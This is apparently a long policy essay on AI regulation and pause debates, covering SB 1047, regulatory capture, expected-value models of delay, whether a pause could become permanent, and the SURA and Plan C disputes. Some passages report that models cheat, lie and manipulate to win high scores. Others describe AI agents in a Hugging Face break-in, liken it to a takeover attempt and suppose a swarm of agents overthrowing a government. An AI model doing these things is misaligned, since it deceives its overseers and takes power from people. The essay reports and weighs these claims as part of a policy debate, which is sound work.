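If the leading companies wanted regulation to protect them, they had a good opportunity in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of those models. Probably no model then on sale was large enough to be covered. Developers would have had to publish and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down a model under their control, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

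The bill had Baptists among its supporters. From the New World reports that the Center for AI Safety, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored the bill and "drafted the bill in all but name". Bootleggers are harder to identify, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that California's might drive companies out of the state. Anthropic withheld its support until legislators had weakened the enforcement provisions. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Musk, whose xAI was a newcomer trying to catch up, supported the bill.

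The opposition also included Andreessen's investment firm, Y Combinator, hundreds of academics and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in part that it covered only the largest models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. This is close to the opposite of the complaint about capture, and lawmakers cannot satisfy both, because exempting more small developers may mean missing more dangerous small models.

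Andreessen's theory predicts that the market leaders would welcome the bill and the challengers would fight it. Among the companies that trained the largest models, mostly the reverse happened. Anthropic best fits the role of bootlegger, because it already did much of what the bill required and compliance would have cost it less than it cost its rivals. But Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill, which a company seeking a high barrier to entry would be unlikely to do. Investors in start-ups did fight the bill, though it exempted nearly all of their companies. They worried partly that Meta would stop publishing the models those companies relied on, so the case supports the open-weight mechanism better than the argument about compliance costs.

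This was one bill in one state, and a company can resist a legislature's rules while hoping to write its own. The L.A. Times columnist thinks companies usually do this, and that the industry accepts regulation "as long as it's regulation it has designed". Altman asked for licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and was recommending a "lighter touch" in October 2026. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on the day it dropped its opposition to four California bills.

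Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October. According to Politico, as quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi objects that the draft would also have overridden significant parts of state law. The danger of a weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws is that it leaves every company less restrained. Such a law does little to keep start-ups out, and they might welcome it, so if this was capture, it was not the kind that Andreessen described. By the end of November Amodei was asking for a law under which states could still set stricter rules.

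### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander (2026) answered the critics on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which lists three motives that people attribute to the companies: advertising their products as powerful, distracting the public from present harms, and capturing regulators. He argues that all three stories are "clearly false".

He first cites the many experts who have nothing to sell. In a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Yann LeCun, the third of the field's "godfathers", is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million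 in shares.

This refutes the idea that the companies invented the fear. It does not refute Andreessen's theory, which requires the Baptists to be sincere. A month before Alexander wrote, Townhall offered a partial answer by questioning the independence of the people who raise the alarm. Jacob Coxon had accepted a scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, and the first three accounts to spread news of his resignation belonged to people whose groups had received money from a fund that directs Jaan Tallinn's giving. Moskovitz and Tallinn are both investors in Anthropic. But Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions when he resigned, so gratitude for a scholarship is an unlikely motive. Open Philanthropy had also taken up AI risk five years before Anthropic existed.

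Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders held these fears before they had companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky about the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said he hoped that organisations building AI could cooperate rather than neglect safety in an arms race. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Amodei's 2026 proposal is so similar that he can hardly have devised it to help a share sale.

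The same story is less flattering to OpenAI. Hedley recalls that whatever he said, Greg Brockman kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman, who with Altman later published OpenAI's plan to limit superintelligence, may have changed his mind, but Alexander's evidence about Amodei does not show that Brockman is sincere. A long-held fear of AI also does not explain why someone prefers one remedy to another. A person who has feared AI since 2013 might favour licensing, a tax on computing or a ban, and may find it easiest to believe in the one that leaves his company in business.

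Finally, Alexander says that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb", and others have given reasons to agree. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", but *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* observed that a sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi points out that the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, so the most worried feel they have to resign before they can speak. A company that wanted to spread fear would encourage its staff to talk. It would also be taking a large risk, since frightened politicians might ban its product, as Sanders and Casar are trying to do.

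That argument is persuasive against a plot, but companies can also profit from a fear, and from the distraction it causes, without having planned either. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic and OpenAI saw Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to advertise their own safety work, though Coxon had accused both of recklessness. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, shares the AI ethicists' worry about distraction and gave the news agency the military use of AI as an example.

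### What sincerity settles

An audit that costs a start-up a tenth of its revenue would cost the same whether the person who proposed it was frightened or greedy. Even if Alexander is right about every motive, a badly written rule would still leave the market to a few companies.

A company can support a good rule out of self-interest. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support an international agreement to limit them, expecting to sell the substitutes. The agreement still worked, and the ozone layer is recovering. People who think that AI could kill everyone may reasonably accept some loss of competition to prevent that. But they still have reason to keep the loss small, because a few companies with no rivals would be harder to control.

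Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a company's word. "I don't see what you see in the lab," Sacks told Amodei and Altman. Much of the evidence that new models are dangerous comes from models that only their makers can examine, so anyone who doubts the companies' honesty has a reason to discount it. Outside evaluators would help even if their presence also benefited Anthropic commercially. AI Central is suspicious because the companies' proposals after the Hugging Face break-in did not address the faulty sandbox that allowed it. But an evaluator with an employee's access could inspect the next sandbox, while critics who rely on public statements cannot.

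Sacks proposed a test of the leading companies' motives. If they really thought their models were too dangerous, they could slow down without waiting for new rules. If they did not slow down, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI halted some of its training later that month, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. By Sacks's test, this counts in their favour, although both companies kept asking for limits that would also bind their rivals.

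The critics also have interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and he and his allies fund political committees that support politicians who want AI to grow. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the story that donors have bought the warnings about AI, though it accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too. Dismissing arguments because their authors might profit would mean dismissing most of the arguments on both sides, without settling whether the rule is a good one.

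### Bans and licences

Regulatory capture is a much stronger objection to licensing than to a ban. Under licensing, the leading companies can keep working, and a costly or slow procedure may hold back the competitors behind them. A ban on superintelligence would stop the product the leaders are racing to build and their investors are funding. Krueger's indefinite moratorium would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than almost anyone. Amodei wants regulators to approve models and opposes a halt. Either self-interest or a sincere belief that his company can build AI safely would lead him to that position.

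A ban could still protect the leading companies' existing business. Under MIRI's draft treaty, companies could keep running their current models, but a newcomer could not legally train one to match them. Open-weight models already in circulation would remain available, which would give customers some protection, but the companies selling closed models would face no new closed-model competitors. The *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids this problem because it would leave anyone free to develop AI short of superintelligence.

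A ban may also lead to licensing when it ends. Once developers had met the *Statement*'s conditions, a government would have to decide who could start. The companies that had kept their researchers and data centres would be the first to get permission.

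## Whether a halt misjudges the risk

Even a rule that favoured no company would be a mistake if it held back a useful technology to prevent an unlikely disaster. Some opponents of a halt think superintelligence would be too weak to kill everyone. Others accept that it might, but argue that delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, or that a society that stopped developing AI would never start again.

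### How powerful a superintelligence would have to be

Ball thinks even a superintelligence would need experiments, money and hidden knowledge. Suppose an AI were designing a deadly virus, and existing data did not show how the virus would behave in the human body. Someone would have to run experiments, and greater intelligence would not make the cells grow faster.

*What if superintelligence is just weak* replies that an AI would not have to be omnipotent to wipe out humanity, only more capable than the people trying to stop it. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI developers, Ralston (2026) compares people facing advanced AI to chimpanzees facing humans. Humans control the planet because of their superior knowledge, intelligence and technology, and nobody worries that chimpanzees will organise a takeover.

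The comparison supports the claim that one species can dominate another without being omnipotent. But humans took many thousands of years to become dominant, and they developed their tools and knowledge largely by trial and error. Ball questions how much of that learning an AI could skip.

In *The Problem*, MIRI's Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use the board game Go to argue that AI can overtake people quickly and that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. Within about a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and played at a superhuman level three days later.

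Go is good evidence against a ceiling but weaker evidence against Ball's argument. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself, and a computer can simulate a game exactly, in moments and at almost no cost. Nobody can simulate an epidemic or a war that accurately. AI might therefore quickly surpass people in fields where it can check its own work quickly, such as mathematics and programming, and advance more slowly where it has to wait for results from the physical world.

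A superintelligence might not need a laboratory, however, if it could gain power by hacking computers and persuading people. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks this is a serious danger. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures he gave that November. He argues that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. He thinks an uncontrolled swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

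Killing everyone would take much more than overthrowing one government. But an AI that controlled a government would have money, laboratories and people to work in them, the things Ball thinks intelligence cannot replace.

People also disagree about whether an AI would want that control. Some optimists point out that today's chatbots both understand what their users mean and act on it. Christiano answers that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Both sides could be right about current systems, since a model can follow ordinary requests faithfully and still cheat when a task is hard and a program is marking its work.

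*What if superintelligence is just weak* describes Ball as ruling out extinction altogether. His argument does not justify that much confidence, because if an AI needs experiments and money, a takeover would be slower and easier to notice but still possible. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, another reply to Ball, praises him as one of the more thoughtful writers on AI policy but calls him seriously wrong about whether a misaligned superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence.

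Ball takes other dangers seriously. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years and called the use of AI in bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously". He also worried about the power AI companies would have if their market values reached $50 trillion. But he thinks a democratic government should mostly react to what its people want rather than act in advance, and a halt imposed before any catastrophe would clearly be acting in advance.

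That approach would be much safer if a superintelligence were weak, because its early failures would give governments time to respond. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, and he thinks people will get the answers too late to respond. Agreeing with Ball about what a superintelligence could do is a reason to watch and wait, but being unsure whether he is right is a weaker one, because waiting is safe only if the warnings arrive in time.

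### How much the estimates can settle

Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be wrong, and that building such a system would be lethal. The argument leads to extinction only if all four steps hold. If someone gives each step a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four hold is about 66 percent (0.9⁴). At 70 percent a step it is 24 percent, and at 50 percent it is 6 percent. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

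Ball mainly disputes the last step. Others doubt the middle steps, among them Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts and has argued for slowing AI since 2022. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she discussed reasons to doubt that superhuman systems would be strongly goal-directed, and that their goals would be bad for people. A person can have such doubts and still support a halt, because even a small chance of extinction may be too much to accept.

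The published estimates also depend on the question asked. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton telling governments to assume a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives his estimate as 10 to 20 percent. Christiano compares the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip, but only if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes people will do better, and a takeover need not kill everyone. Irving also gives a figure of about 50 percent, but for the chance that everyone dies.

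In the survey that Alexander cited, over half of the AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. This is better evidence that the fear is common than that it is correct, because someone can know a great deal about training neural networks without being good at predicting wars or epidemics. "Similarly bad" could also include outcomes that some people would survive, and the count of people who answered 10 percent or more combines those who see a modest danger with those who expect disaster.

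Since nobody can calculate the risk, it helps to ask how large it would have to be before a halt was worth its cost.

### What a year's delay would cost

About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, roughly 60 million people. Accelerationists argue that advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a superintelligence would either end all death or kill everyone. If it were delayed by a year, about 0.75 percent of the people now alive would die before it could save them.

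Each percentage point of catastrophe risk is an expected loss of 1 percent of the people alive today. To break even, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of those who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the initial risk was 20 percent, for example, the required reduction would be about 0.6 points.

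Even if the cures took time, a one-year delay would result in about one more year's deaths. A superintelligence that needed ten years to end death would finish a year later if it started a year later.

The reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay is smaller if AI could prevent only some deaths. It is also smaller if future people count, because extinction would prevent their lives too, whereas a year's delay would affect very few of them. If the lives at stake in a catastrophe were ten times the number of people now alive, the same reduction in risk would save ten times as many lives. The table gives the approximate reduction needed, in percentage points.

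| Deaths that superintelligence would prevent | Counting only people now alive | Counting 10 times as many lives | Counting 100 times as many lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| **Half** | 0.375 | 0.0375 | 0.00375 |
| **A tenth** | 0.075 | 0.0075 | 0.00075 |

Ralston's argument belongs in the lower rows. He believes advanced AI will save lives, but thinks developers can do this with specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He would also spread the benefits of existing models more widely. A halt would not cause the deaths that such systems could prevent while it lasted.

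Relying on specialised systems works well for road accidents, where engineers already know what they want the machine to do. It is less certain to work for ageing, which nobody knows how to stop. A general system that could plan research across many fields might find a treatment decades before a collection of narrow tools, and in that case the delay would still lead to many deaths. Fewer of these lives would also be saved under a halt if its rules covered specialised systems too.

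### How quickly waiting makes AI safer

A reduction of 0.75 points in a year may be easy or impossible, depending on how fast researchers learn to make AI safe. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* compares releasing a system now with waiting while the risk declines. Let *r* be the chance that releasing it now causes a catastrophe, *d* the fraction by which that risk falls each year, and *m* the chance of dying from something else during the year. The chances of survival are:

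- Release now: 1 − *r*
- Wait a year, then release: (1 − *m*) × (1 − *r*(1 − *d*))

The two are equal when *r* is roughly *m*/(*m* + *d*), and waiting is better only when *r* is higher than that.

In the model's own example, the risk of releasing the system falls by a tenth each year, and humanity has a 0.1 percent chance each year of dying out for some other reason. The best policy would then be to wait until the risk was about 1 percent. But people also care about their own survival, and a person is much more likely than the whole species to die in a given year. Someone who cares only about people now alive, and expects superintelligence to end death, would set *m* at 0.75 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The next table starts with a 20 percent risk.

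| What matters | If the risk falls by a tenth each year | If the risk falls by a hundredth each year |
|---|---|---|
| **Survival of people now alive** | Release at about 7 percent, after 10 years | Release at once, since any risk below about 43 percent is acceptable |
| **Survival of humanity** | Release at about 1 percent, after 29 years | Release at about 9 percent, after 78 years |

In the model, even someone who ignores future generations should want to wait about a decade if researchers make good progress on safety. If progress is very slow, the same person should go ahead despite a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, a conclusion many people would find monstrous. The model treats a death from illness and a death in a catastrophe as equally bad. Someone may reject that, for instance because a company chose to risk the catastrophe, while nobody chose the illness.

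The case for a halt also assumes that waiting always reduces the risk. This may be false if only the careful companies stop, or if the halt creates an overhang, a buildup of unused resources such as computing power that allows rapid progress once the halt ends.

Supporters of a ban have another answer to the claim that delay sacrifices the sick. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends that dying people sign up for brain preservation, in the hope that a later society can revive them. It argues that this would give them a better chance of survival than a rogue superintelligence would. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so the advice will persuade only people who already think superintelligence would almost certainly kill them. A patient who put that risk at 20 percent would have good reason to prefer taking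 a chance on the AI.

The same page makes a better point about consent. As far as its writers know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. Many might refuse. But governments would not necessarily ask them before imposing a halt either, so the point is a stronger argument for a public decision about AI than for any particular answer.

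### How effective altruists treated a critic

Some effective altruists want AI to advance faster. Matthew Barnett, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up AI. On the EA Forum he wrote that he still held the movement's main principles, such as using evidence, prioritizing the largest problems and caring equally about foreigners. But he thought the case for slowing AI depended on many questionable factual assumptions.

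The previous table shows how people with the same values can disagree so strongly about a halt. Two people who care equally about everyone now alive should reach different conclusions if one expects waiting to reduce the risk by a tenth each year and the other expects a hundredth, and neither has to be selfish or indifferent to death.

Barnett complained that the movement did not treat this as an ordinary disagreement. He wrote that a prominent member had called him a "sellout and traitor" on X simply because he had co-founded an AI start-up. Others in the discussion identified the member as Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause.

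One of Barnett's critics replied that the accusation was about money rather than opinions. Barnett had worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and some of its funders were worried about the technology. The critic alleged that he was now using the results of that work to speed AI up. Barnett denied this, saying that Mechanize had separate funding and no plans to make meaningful use of the data or tools from his earlier jobs, and that he had never spent money meant for slowing AI on speeding it up. The critic then corrected the description of the funders' aim, which was to understand AI's progress in order to make it safer.

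Several members defended Barnett. One called Elmore's post unreasonable and said that people who disagreed about AI could both be trying to do the most good. Another pointed out that Barnett had publicly argued against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so he had never supported the cause he was accused of betraying. Others thought his company had damaged trust, because funders might now hesitate to support researchers with unpopular views. Barnett compared the hostility to the behaviour of a cult, but later conceded that the comparison had probably "generated more heat than light".

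One insult is poor evidence about a whole movement, especially when other members objected to it. But the episode does affect how much weight outsiders should give to agreement within the movement. If people who doubt the case for a slowdown expect others to call them traitors, some will keep quiet, and agreement will seem stronger than it is. Outsiders could also give Barnett's position less weight because he now has a financial interest in faster progress, although he held his views before he had the company.

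### Whether a pause would become permanent

In 2023 Barnett's main worry was that a temporary pause would never end. On 30 November 2026 the pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy gave a more detailed account of how that could happen. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate existential risk, and that people may never get a better opportunity than they have now.

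The argument starts from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers train it with more computation. Developers can get more computation when chips become cheaper, a long-running trend known as Moore's law, or when investors provide more money to buy them. wolajacy thinks that investment explains the recent surge, and that progress no longer looks exponential after adjusting for the amount spent.

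Investment in AI depends on momentum, interest rates and market sentiment. Investors pay for enormous data centres because they expect much better models, and each better model encourages them to invest again. A pause would break that cycle, and investors who had lost confidence might not return when governments lifted the pause. For this reason, wolajacy expects a pause to cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding for AI in which only Moore's law would still drive progress.

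This prediction is plausible for the first years after a pause. A company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres might go bankrupt if it could not train the models that were supposed to pay for them. But Moore's law would eventually make up for much of the lost investment. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as Belrose assumed in 2023, it grows 100-fold in about 17 years and 1,000-fold in about 25. Many more companies could then afford a training run that only the richest can afford today. Researchers would also find better algorithms, unless the pause prohibited that work.

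AI research recovered from earlier AI winters, when funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Neural networks, the basis of today's models, were unfashionable for years before they became dominant in the 2010s. The argument therefore gives much more reason to fear that a halt would delay superintelligence by decades than that it would prevent it forever.

### The chance of never restarting

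Even a small chance of a permanent stop might outweigh the benefit of a pause. Suppose a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent, and that a future with safe superintelligence scores 1 and a catastrophe scores 0. The expected score is 0.8 without a pause and 0.9 with a pause after which development resumes.

Let *q* be the chance that development never resumes. If a world without superintelligence is worth nothing, the expected score with the pause is 0.9 × (1 − *q*). This equals 0.8 when *q* is one-ninth, so the pause is worthwhile only if *q* is below about 11 percent.

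The assumption that such a world is worth nothing is very strong, because it makes ordinary human life no better than extinction. If it is worth *v*, the pause scores 0.9 × (1 − *q*) + *qv*, and the highest acceptable chance of never restarting is 0.1/(0.9 − *v*):

| Value of a world that never builds superintelligence | Highest acceptable chance of never restarting |
|---|---|
| **0** | 11 percent |
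| **0.25** | 15 percent |
| **0.5** | 25 percent |
| **0.8 or more** | Any chance, even certainty |

In the last row, a permanent stop is at least as good as taking a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, so the pause cannot make things worse.

People can reasonably choose very different values for *v*. Someone who expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,000 with it, and who counts only years of life, would set it at 0.04. The limit would then be about 12 percent, close to the original figure. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish for thousands of generations without superintelligence would set it much higher. Alexander, who was pessimistic in 2023 about civilisation's prospects without AI, would probably choose a value in between.

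The answer also depends on the initial risk. If a pause cut the risk from 50 to 40 percent, the same 10-point improvement, it would be justified even with *v* at 0 and up to a 17 percent chance that development never restarted. If it cut the risk only from 2 to 1 percent, the limit would be about 1 percent. People who think the danger is small therefore need to be almost sure that a pause will end to justify one.

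For people now alive, a very long pause would be partly equivalent to a permanent one, because some of them would die before it ended. About 11 percent would die in roughly 15 years. If superintelligence would otherwise have ended death, a pause longer than that would lose more of their lives than it saved by cutting the risk from 20 to 10 percent. Anyone who wants a halt of several decades has to expect a larger reduction in risk, doubt that AI would save so many people, or count the lives of future generations.

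### Grace's replies

*Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), published three weeks before wolajacy's essay, rejects two of the essay's main assumptions. Grace thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much, because the harm from overregulation is "minuscule" compared with the harm from doing too little. She adds that badly designed regulation will often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers the same minor kind of harm.

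The calculations support her if the delay is short or future people count. In one unnecessary year of delay, at most 0.75 percent of the people now alive would die, compared with an expected loss of 10 percent if governments failed to cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent. The calculations do not support the word "minuscule" if the delay lasts 15 years and superintelligence would have ended death. Some bad rules might also cause harms other than delay, such as giving less careful developers the lead or leaving the technology to a few powerful companies.

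Grace also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who does not want the flames put out, in case they can never get warm again. "Forever is a long time", she writes, and people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She also thinks those who insist on going ahead now distrust their successors too much, since they would give up a huge amount to keep the decision in their own hands.

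Her comparison assumes that the danger is as obvious as a fire, which Ball would deny, but her point about restarting does not depend on it. If people expected superintelligence to end disease or provide a decisive military advantage, many governments and companies would keep looking for a way to resume. That makes a permanent worldwide halt hard to maintain, even for people who want one. Human cloning has stayed banned for decades, but demand for it was always far weaker. Grace complained in 2022 that people were inconsistent, being extraordinarily ambitious about building AI but unambitious about slowing it. Opponents of a pause make the reverse mistake if they trust today's engineers to create a superintelligence but doubt that later ones could resume the work.

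Nuclear power is a more worrying precedent. It was valuable and people still knew how to build reactors, yet American construction stalled for decades after the 1970s. Other countries kept building, so the world did not lose the technology. Under a strict global halt on AI, no country would continue development, and a slow approval process could keep it far below the level people would choose if they reconsidered the tradeoffs each year.

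Grace also disagrees with people who see the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that campaigners would be reckless to awaken. How the public behaves would affect how a pause ends as well as how it begins. Voters frightened enough to demand a halt might not trust experts who later said it was safe to resume, but they would have a strong reason to listen if superintelligence could cure their relatives.

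Her reply works best against the worry that a pause would become permanent by accident, but some people want a pause that could last. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes plans for a global pause that would "hopefully" continue for decades. People would use that time either to prepare for superintelligence, for example by solving alignment or making humans more intelligent, or to "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Under the second option, development would not restart if the pause worked as intended. Even supporters who want development to restart may set a standard that nobody can meet. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that a pause is really a stop because nobody will ever know that alignment has been solved.

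Deliberately making a halt permanent would be sensible if researchers spent thirty years on alignment and still expected superintelligence to kill everyone. A halt would be a failure if it continued despite reassuring evidence because officials had built careers on it or one government wanted to hold back another. Supporters could reduce that danger by stating in advance, more precisely than MIRI's draft treaty does, who would judge the evidence and what evidence would end the halt.

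## Whether a company should stop alone

No government had agreed to a halt by the end of 2026, so people who feared AI also had to decide what a company should do without one. Some wanted any company that took the danger seriously to stop immediately, whatever its rivals did. Others were just as worried but thought this would leave the most dangerous work to the least careful companies. Scott Alexander opposes stopping alone in his essay *Against SURA*, where he named the idea "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA.

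His definition, which Zvi quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, has three parts. Companies that understand the alignment problem have a duty to stop. Their worried employees should resign, even if they work on safety. A country whose government understands the problem should ban or heavily restrict AI, even if it expects other countries to carry on. Alexander complains that supporters of SURA have no plan for what happens if the race continues without them.

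In March, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, he had objected that critics of a pause kept falsely claiming it had to be unilateral. By autumn he was arguing with allies who thought a unilateral pause was a duty.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* describes him as a 27-year-old mathematician who had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called entering the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

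That last objection would hold even if Anthropic had judged the odds correctly, because the people who would die if the gamble failed had no say in it.

According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he had worked there for only four months. He expected that pressure to race would eventually make it skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought people used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

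Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, but added that current models could not do it. He and Coxon agreed about the danger but reached opposite conclusions about where a worried researcher should work, and Hubinger kept his job.

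Coxon is only a partial example of SURA. He stopped and raised awareness, but he also wanted the companies to coordinate and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He thought incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in made informal agreements between American companies easier to imagine.

### Elmore's criticism

Holly Elmore takes a stricter view. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told the podcast host Liron Shapira in the summer of 2026. In that interview, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said she had called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" after he joined the company. She also criticised Yudkowsky, Zvi and Shapira himself, none of whom works for an AI company.

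Elmore's position makes most sense if safety researchers do little to change what a company does but make it look trustworthy, which helps it recruit and raise money. In that case, a kind and conscientious employee could do more harm than a cynical one. Her position makes less sense if those researchers sometimes persuade the company to delay a model or find a fault that others would have missed. Shapira, a member of Elmore's organisation, asks whether her approach alienates allies for little benefit.

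The parts of Alexander's definition that concern people and companies also have to be judged separately here. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure slowed Anthropic slightly without reducing its safety research. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose safety research and might not slow down. The case for resigning is therefore much stronger for someone in Coxon's job than in Hubinger's, unless the safety researcher's departure would shock the public far more.

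### Why Alexander wants careful companies to stay ahead

Alexander would prefer that nobody raced, and his first choice is a global agreement he calls Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released a detailed version in July, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a joint regulatory regime with China as essential to it. But Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail. He calls the alternatives Plan C, and thinks a large share of humanity's chances depends on carrying it out well.

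Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C in four steps:

1. Companies that care about alignment race ahead and widen their lead over those that do not.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

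In this plan, a company needs a lead over its rivals to have time for caution. If it is a year ahead, it can spend months studying a dangerous model without losing first place. If every careful company stopped now, careless ones would reach the critical point first and have no reason to wait there. Mass resignations could have a similar effect inside a company, because the people who remained would be those who worried least.

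The months at the end may also be worth more than months today. Zvi agrees with Alexander that success under Plan C would mean keeping current methods working until AI can do the alignment research itself. Thousands of AIs doing research might then achieve in a few months what people could not in years. But in *The Curve Bends You*, his account of an October AI conference, Zvi calls this close to the worst possible plan. An AI whose goals were slightly wrong could pass the error on to its successors, each of which would make it worse.

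Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that he put the overall chance of doom at 25 percent, and that a really good version of Plan C had at least a 90 percent chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander explained that he had reached the 90 percent figure by cutting his 25 percent guess by a little more than half, because a really good Plan C was much better than what he expected to happen.

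Nicholas Decker claims in *Three Points About AI Safety* that a pause is really a stop. If he is right, a company that stopped alone and waited for proof of alignment would leave the field to its rivals for good. Decker discloses sponsorship by Mechanize, Matthew Barnett's start-up, which would benefit if readers rejected a halt, so there is reason to check the claim. It does look too strong, because a company could resume on evidence well short of certainty, which is how it makes every other decision about safety.

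### The replies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts to what openly aggressive technologists already want, which is for the good guys to build AI first because it is dangerous. He cites one of Alexander's own old essays, which distinguished between weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, and those that favour people who are right, such as logical argument. Buterin places racing in the first group because it works equally well for anyone who can buy enough chips.

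Another problem with a rule that the most responsible company should race is that every company can believe it is the most responsible. According to Coxon, Anthropic already believes this about itself, and its founders' break with OpenAI added another company to the race.

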